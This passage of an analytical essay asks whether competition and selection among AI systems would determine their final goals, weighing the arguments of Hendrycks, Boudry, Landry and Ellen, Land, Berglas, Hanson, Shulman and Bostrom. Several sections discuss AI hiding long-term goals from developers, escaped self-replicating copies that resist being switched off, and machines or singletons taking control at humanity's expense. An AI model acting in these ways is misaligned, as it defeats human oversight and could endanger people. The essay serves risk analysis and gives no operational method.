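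Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain how the selfishness arose. They have seen no good reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, as an explanation by natural selection would require. Their answer works against Hendrycks's argument, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, because an AI with some other long-term goal could also have a reason to hide that goal. That danger comes from planning, as in Omohundro's argument, and doesn't require a population evolving over generations.

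### How much people still choose

In his 2025 essay, Boudry grants that some AI systems improve themselves without direct supervision, but says that people still decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, didn't produce GPT-5 by itself.

Writing the code for a new model introduces variation, while deciding whether to keep the model is selection. A company could let an AI write all the code and still decide which models to train, keep and sell. If the AI also directed the research, it would have some part in selection, because whoever leads a project usually chooses which ideas to pursue.

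Companies select against bad behaviour they can see. Boudry notes that they rush to update chatbots that encourage suicide or urge journalists to leave their spouses, and that some models have become so cautious that users complain they are boring. The case is harder if a company's internal tests show that a valuable new model doesn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. Boudry and Friederich would expect the company to fix the model or drop it. But the company might feel pressure to release it if a rival were about to release a similar one, and it can only respond to problems its tests catch.

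If AI systems did begin to choose their own successors, Boudry and Friederich expect that they would plan the process, perhaps with more foresight than people have, so selection would not necessarily become blind. Such planning would weaken the derivation in a different way. An AI that wanted paperclips would presumably choose successors that wanted paperclips too, so we would need to know its goal to predict theirs.

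### Going feral

If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money, Hendrycks and his critics Boudry and Friederich would all expect selection to favour systems that preserve themselves and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals that escape and "go feral". Dingoes, for example, descend from dogs that people brought to Australia thousands of years ago, and they have long chosen their own mates.

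In a later essay for Human Progress, Boudry calls this the most likely way for people to create a dangerous AI by accident, and says that self-replicating AI should probably be banned. He rejects Omohundro's argument that planning alone would lead an AI to protect itself, so in his view the danger depends heavily on reproduction. Someone who accepts Omohundro's argument would also have reason to worry about the first escaped copy.

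Escape alone isn't enough for evolution. A program that copies its weights exactly from one computer to another is like a computer virus that never mutates, and it stays near the marginal end of Godfrey-Smith's scale. To evolve, the copies would have to change, pass on their changes and keep copying themselves for many generations. They would also have to find computers to run on, even though most computer owners would object.

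Even then, success would depend on the environment. If owners searched their machines for intruders, small, inconspicuous programs might do best, much as Ray's 45-instruction parasites did in Tierra. If copies could earn money by doing useful work, the most helpful might spread. Boudry expects long selection in the wild to produce something like a hardy weed. That is plausible, but weeds are hardy in different ways, such as spreading seeds on the wind, as dandelions do, or regrowing from pieces of root, as bindweed does.

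### An ecosystem of machines

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make a bolder claim, which they call substrate-needs convergence (a substrate is the material a system is made of). They argue that machines able to maintain themselves without people would eventually make the earth uninhabitable for living things, whatever goals their makers had given them. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, limits it to AI systems that persist and form a fully self-sufficient ecosystem. This excludes current AI, which depends on people for power and repairs.

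According to the argument, a self-sufficient system has to make new parts as old ones break, which means running mines, chemical plants and chip factories. The parts also change as the system learns and redesigns its hardware. Every part affects its surroundings, for example by giving off heat or waste, and some of these effects happen to help parts of the same kind last or get made again. Parts with helpful effects therefore become more common, and over time the surroundings come to suit them.

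Machines and living things need different surroundings. People need breathable air and temperatures within a narrow range. Computer chips work over a wider range, and making them takes furnaces at around 1,000 degrees. Oxygen and moisture keep people alive but corrode metal. Landry and Ellen conclude that selection would push conditions towards what suits hardware, and that people would die out as a side effect.

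No machine has to have this as a goal, so the argument needs neither Omohundro's planning agent nor step 4 of the derivation. It also gives little support to a universal measure, because what helps a part last depends on its design and on the parts around it. A water-cooled computer, for example, needs different surroundings from a solar panel in a desert. Even if the theory is right, it predicts what the machines would do to the planet, but they could still have almost any final goal.

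*What if Alignment is Not Enough*, a summary that Ellen helped edit, takes no position on whether the theory is true, although its writer became less sceptical while studying it.

### Could machines stop the drift?

The obvious objection is that machines clever enough to run the whole economy could notice and correct harmful changes. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough* argues that control should be easier for a superintelligence, because people use intelligence to build safeguards. The rest of the argument depends on such a system failing to control its own parts.

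Ellen replies that control reaches only the effects a system can detect, model and act on, whereas selection works through all effects. Correcting errors may even favour those that escape detection. Suppose 10,000 parts have a harmful fault. In 9,990 of them, a test finds the fault 99 per cent of the time, and in the other 10 it never does. After two rounds of testing, about 1 detectable fault remains, along with all 10 hidden ones.

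But the total has also fallen from 10,000 to about 11. The hidden faults become a threat only if the parts that contain them get copied more often than others and nobody finds a better test. To keep conditions safe, a system has to control only the effects that would build up, just as a thermostat can regulate a room without tracking every molecule of air. One reply in the discussion of the same summary separates the claim that control is imperfect from the claim that the failures are serious enough to accumulate. Ellen's comparison of control with selection supports the first claim. The theory also needs the second to be true of every possible system, because it holds that a safe one is impossible in principle.

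Engineers might instead keep machines and living things apart, perhaps by leaving the earth to people and the rest of the solar system to machines. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* argues that the barrier would have to stay perfect forever, because a single gap would let through machines that could multiply and consume everything alive. A barrier with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years but only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000.

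This calculation assumes that the risk never falls. If engineers halved it every century, it would be about 1 per cent in the first century, 0.5 per cent in the second, and so on, adding up to about 2 per cent over all future time. An imperfect barrier could therefore have about a 98 per cent chance of lasting forever. The argument also assumes that nobody can repair a breach. People have sometimes reversed an invasion, as when conservationists cleared the island of South Georgia of rats that ships had brought there. But machines that copied themselves quickly and hid well might be much harder to remove.

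Critics have also suggested that machines might choose restraint. Most Hindus in India don't eat beef, although cattle are plentiful and can't defend themselves. Ellen answers that this custom is only a few thousand years old, and that people and cattle need much the same environment. He adds that restraint among machines would work only if nearly all of them held back, because the few that didn't would keep growing.

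That is a serious problem for voluntary restraint, but others can restrain agents that won't restrain themselves. Hendrycks proposes an alliance of AI systems that would join forces against any member trying to take over, and a single dominant agent might police its parts even more easily. Similarly, the human body usually stops or destroys cells that divide without limit, although such cells leave more copies than their neighbours. Cancer shows that this policing can fail, even though a body needs it to work for only about a century.

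Another objection is that evolution is slow. Life took about 3.7 billion years to produce a species that could cause a mass extinction by itself, but Landry estimates that self-sufficient machines would cause one in less than 500 years. In support, Ellen says that machines would start with working software instead of evolving it from nothing, could share it almost instantly, and could build new parts in days or months. These are good reasons to expect machines to change faster than animals, but they don't establish the 500-year figure. If the change did take centuries, people would have that long to notice it, but whether they could still respond would depend on how much of the machinery they still controlled.

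## Long-run competition and whether it fixes final goals

Landry and Ellen's theory does not specify what the machines would want. Berglas thinks competition would determine that too. In his view, a goal such as making paperclips can last for a while, but selection eventually removes every final goal except existence. The philosopher Nick Land makes a similar claim about intelligence.

### Land's case for intelligence

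Defenders of the orthogonality thesis treat self-protection, resource acquisition and self-improvement as means to some other goal. Land replied in blog posts in the 2010s that nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating useful means. Animals, for example, came to want food and sex because these led to descendants. Intelligence improves every other means, so he expected it to become what advanced minds ultimately want.

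He also argues that no mind can be both highly intelligent and bound to a fixed goal, because a mind has to want to think. But a paperclip-maker would want to think whenever thinking led to more paperclips. It would have to choose between becoming cleverer and making paperclips only when becoming cleverer no longer helped it make more, perhaps when it had little time left.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* restates Land's position as a claim about selection. It argues that machines that value intelligence for its own sake should tend to win, because intelligence is "fitness across niches", while a shell or a claw helps in one kind of environment. On this view, we shouldn't expect the winners to be kind to people. As evidence that goals broaden as minds improve, the essay cites rockets and the Large Hadron Collider, which evolved urges to explore and gain status led people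 to build.

This is good evidence that intelligence changes goals, but not that it makes them converge. The essay also mentions monasteries, birth control and people who ruin their lives over chess. If human history is a guide, intelligence lets goals diverge from fitness in many directions.

Supporters of the general idea also disagree about which goal competition would leave. Land says intelligence, Berglas says existence, and Tyler's universal utility function is entropy production. A machine whose only goal was to exist might settle near a small, long-lived star and do as little as possible, while one whose goal was intelligence would keep building computers.

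### What a narrow goal costs

Berglas and the 2026 essay both assume that a goal like making paperclips puts a machine at a disadvantage. This is true if the machine makes paperclips throughout the competition. Suppose two machines start with equal resources and can double them each year, but one uses 1 per cent of its resources on paperclips each year before doubling the rest. It will have 37 per cent as much as its rival after 100 years and about 0.004 per cent as much after 1,000.

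A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run would instead invest everything, defend itself as its rivals do, and make the paperclips once the contest was over. Until then, it would only have to store its goal. If each copy of the machine took up a terabyte and its goal took up a kilobyte, the goal would occupy a billionth of the copy. Even if that slowed growth by the same proportion, the paperclip-makers would be only 0.1 per cent behind after a million generations. In a population much smaller than a billion, drift would matter more than this disadvantage.

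The essay anticipates this argument. It grants that a machine can gather resources without valuing them for their own sake, but replies that selection also tests whether the machine's motives hold together as it learns and changes. To keep its goal, a paperclip-maker would have to:

- learn enough science and strategy to win
- keep its idea of a paperclip intact whenever its picture of the world changed
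- go on wanting paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training
- refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptive
- defend itself against rivals that pursue power directly

Its rivals face most of these burdens too. A machine that values intelligence also has to learn science, defend itself, decide what counts as intelligence whenever its understanding of minds changes, and refuse changes that would make it value something else. Learning where a goal came from doesn't necessarily weaken it either, since people who know that evolution gave them a liking for sweetness still like sweet things.

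Waiting is risky because a goal that has no effect on behaviour during the contest can degrade, and selection will neither remove nor repair it. One of Hintze's lineages of language models lost facts in this way. A paperclip-maker is better placed than those models, because it can foresee the loss and check its goal against stored copies. The main remaining burden is this checking, which takes few resources for a file but might take many more for a mind that keeps rewriting itself.

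In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas compares a machine's goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which a puff of wind will eventually knock over for good. He assumes that a machine that lost its paperclip goal would default to wanting to exist. But on Omohundro's account, the machine protected itself only because that led to more paperclips. If it came to value all outcomes equally, every action would have the same expected utility, so it would have no reason to defend itself. It could displace other machines only if something else, such as habit or a second goal, led it to keep protecting itself.

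### Could simple copies beat clever ones?

A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* doubts that the most intelligent agents would win. Ants do very well because they fit their surroundings closely, even though they evolve slowly. Small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources, and could take useful parts from competitors far more reliably than animals can acquire genes. Huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might therefore beat a few very intelligent ones.

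The essayist replies that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could easily change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. But the United States government spent years spraying large areas of the South to eradicate imported fire ants, and the ants kept spreading. A superintelligence might succeed where people failed, and some simple copiers depend on more complete ones, as the parasites in Tierra did. Still, if simple agents win even in some environments, selection doesn't always favour intelligence.

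The essay lists results that would count against it, including agents optimising for intelligence routinely losing to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments. This is a fair test in principle, but a patient paperclip-maker would also spend the contest making itself more intelligent. If it won, observers could easily mistake it for an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake.

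### Goals that can't wait

Bostrom considered what competition might do to human values in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, people who have become software hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, because this is more efficient, until nobody conscious is left. In another, minds remain conscious but do nothing but work, because those that spend time on humour, art or friendship are outcompeted.

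A paperclip-maker can wait, because a paperclip made in a billion years is as good to it as one made today. Waiting is less useful to someone who values talking with friends, because they want to live that way and can't save up a lifetime of conversations for the end. A lineage could still plan to fill the universe with happy lives after the contest, if it kept to the plan. Competition therefore puts more pressure on goals about how the competitors themselves live than on goals about how the universe eventually turns out.

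### Colonists at the frontier

The economist Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, used selection to predict behaviour in much more detail. In his model, colonists travel between stars in small craft that he calls seeds. A seed lands at a star, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an unoccupied star, so whoever arrives first gets it. The number of surviving seeds per colony is

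G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources the colony has when it launches, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive.

Suppose a seed requires 1 unit of resources, and 1 in 1,000 survives a journey of 10 light-years at half the speed of light. A colony starts with 1 unit and doubles its resources every 10 years. After 100 years it can launch about 1,000 seeds, one of which arrives. Each generation takes 120 years, so the colonists advance at about 8 per cent of the speed of light. A colony that waited 200 years could launch a million seeds, and 1,000 would arrive. But its descendants would advance at less than 5 per cent of the speed of light and find the stars ahead of them already occupied.

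Hanson proves that at a stable frontier exactly one seed per colony survives on average. If more survived, some colonists could launch earlier or fly further and pull ahead. He also works out how much of their resources colonists should devote to making seeds tougher. If the danger is constant along the route and a plain seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of arriving, a seed twice as tough has a one-in-a-million chance. A million of the tougher seeds would therefore produce as many arrivals on average as a trillion plain ones.

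He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists would use whatever supports fast growth and leave the rest, because slow projects would delay them. He concludes that they would mainly value whatever keeps them at the frontier.

However, colonists with another final goal could behave in almost the same way. Suppose a colony in the example also builds a machine to turn the leftover material into paperclips. If the machine takes as much to build as one seed, the colony would launch only about five days later. Over 10,000 generations, such delays would add up to more than a century, so the colony's descendants would eventually lose a long race for the same stars. But the equipment that launches the seeds may have to stay behind anyway. If it could make paperclips after the last launch, there might be no delay.

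The model also depends on many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short journeys, which gives selection many chances to act, while settlers who travel very long distances would go through few generations. If 1 landing in 1,000 changed a colony's values, a lineage's values would change about ten times over 10,000 short journeys, but would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of changing at all over two long ones. With so few long journeys, selection could act on little except the differences between the original settlers.

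Most colonised space would eventually lie far behind the frontier, so Hanson also models the colonists who fall behind. He assumes they keep their ancestors' preferences, and concludes that they would hurry to catch up. He thinks the model's most serious omission may be that it ignores slower waves of colonists with different preferences. A second wave travelling from the same origin at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49.

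In a later essay, Hanson (2008) says the forecast depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Biologists can use selection to predict behaviour because genes, animals and tribes coordinate only locally. Colonists who coordinated over larger distances could agree to leave some resources alone.

### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition among emulations, which are software copies of human brains, would favour groups of copies whose members are willing to be deleted for the sake of the group.

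Such a group could save an emulation when it is rested and working at its best, start a fresh copy for each short task, then delete the copy and reuse the computer. Suppose an emulation at its best does twice as much work per hour as it does on average. If competition pushed the price of work down to what these fresh copies cost to run, an emulation that insisted on running continuously would earn only half of what its computer cost. The group could also test training methods or software changes on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest.

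This is the opposite of self-preservation for each copy, as it is for the worker ants that seal the nest from outside. The group may still protect itself fiercely, and might even start a war that destroyed nine-tenths of its members, since it could soon replace them.

Shulman says many combinations of values and beliefs could lead a copy to accept deletion. One copy might think it survives if a near-identical copy does. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person would survive having their body destroyed and an exact copy built elsewhere. Another might expect to die but accept this, as a soldier might for a country. Selection would favour both copies equally, and their groups could have quite different aims.

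Deleting workers also protects a group's aims. If a group replaces each worker after a short time with a fresh copy from the same saved state, the workers' values have little chance to drift. Deletion can therefore help a group keep almost any final goal while also helping it compete.

### Ending the contest

Competition can't remove a goal if the competition stops first. It could stop under what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level and can prevent challenges to its control. A singleton might be one superintelligent machine, but *What is a Singleton?* also includes a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another, and a world in which all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values.

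A binding agreement might also work. Shulman suggests that distrustful groups of emulations could police a treaty with joint inspection teams of copies from every group. The inspectors would be allowed to send only short public messages, which would make it hard to pass on secrets, and the groups would regularly return them to a saved state. He thinks emulations would have a strong reason to seek such a treaty, because unlimited competition could force them to adopt changes to their minds that risked insanity or a loss of their values.

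A singleton could preserve its goal by keeping several copies of it and restoring any that differed from the majority. If each copy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error between checks, the chance that most copies had errors would be about 3 in a million with three copies and 1 in 100 million with five. In the Price equation's terms, selection would have no rivals to act on, and copying errors would stay close to zero.

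This calculation assumes that errors occur independently. If every copy learned the same new physics and reinterpreted "paperclip" in the same way, comparing the copies wouldn't reveal the error. The essay is right that a goal might change like this even without competition. But selection wouldn't have caused the change, and the change wouldn't necessarily bring the goal closer to intelligence or survival.

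### The work of keeping control

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls the possibility of a singleton locking in a stupid goal "the real crux". It replies that even after defeating every rival, the singleton would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants. The essay also describes it as odd that a machine could be reflective enough to conquer its rivals but never notice that its goal was left over from training.

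The machine could notice this and still keep its goals, as people do. The need for intelligence is a stronger point, but it shows only that the singleton would have to stay intelligent, which it could do as a means to making paperclips. In a race, using 1 per cent more resources than a rival on things other than growth can eventually be fatal, but a singleton could use half its resources to keep control and the other half to make paperclips, because nobody would be growing faster.

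Variation inside the singleton is a more serious threat. Its parts could start to spread for their own sake, as cancer cells do. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a distant part could grow for a very long time before the centre could respond. Each part would therefore need its own way of detecting and correcting errors, and all of these would have to keep working, or selection would begin again among the parts.

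The contest might also become less intense without a singleton. Suppose all the available stars have owners, and an attacker needs three times as many resources as the defender to take one. Two owners of equal strength could each spend up to two-thirds of their resources on whatever they liked and still be safe from the other. Their final goals could therefore affect how they used their resources long before either controlled everything.

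### Which goals competition removes

Competition restricts final goals to some extent. The table shows what agents with different goals would do in a long contest, assuming they are equally capable and plan well.

| Final goal | During the contest | If the agent's resources become secure |
|---|---|---|
| As much intelligence as possible | Invests, improves itself and defends its resources | Builds more computers |
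| As many paperclips as possible, whenever they are made | Invests, improves itself and defends its resources | Makes paperclips |
| As many happy lives as possible, whenever people live them | Invests, improves itself and defends its resources | Creates happy people |
| As many paperclips as possible this year | Spends everything at once | Unlikely to get this far |
| To use as little electricity as possible | Shuts down | Unlikely to get this far |

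Selection would tend to remove the last two goals, because one makes an agent impatient and the other gives it a reason to stop running. It would not similarly favor any of the first three over the others. Agents with these goals would differ in how well they judged when the contest was over, and one that started making paperclips too early would fall behind. But an agent that wanted happy people could make the same mistake.

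If the contest is long and intense enough, we can predict that the survivors will invest, adapt and protect whatever lets their lineage continue, even if that means deleting individual copies. We can predict little about what they would do with their resources afterwards. If the contest never ended, a patient AI whose final goal is to make paperclips might never make any, and Berglas would have predicted its behaviour correctly even though he was wrong about its goal.
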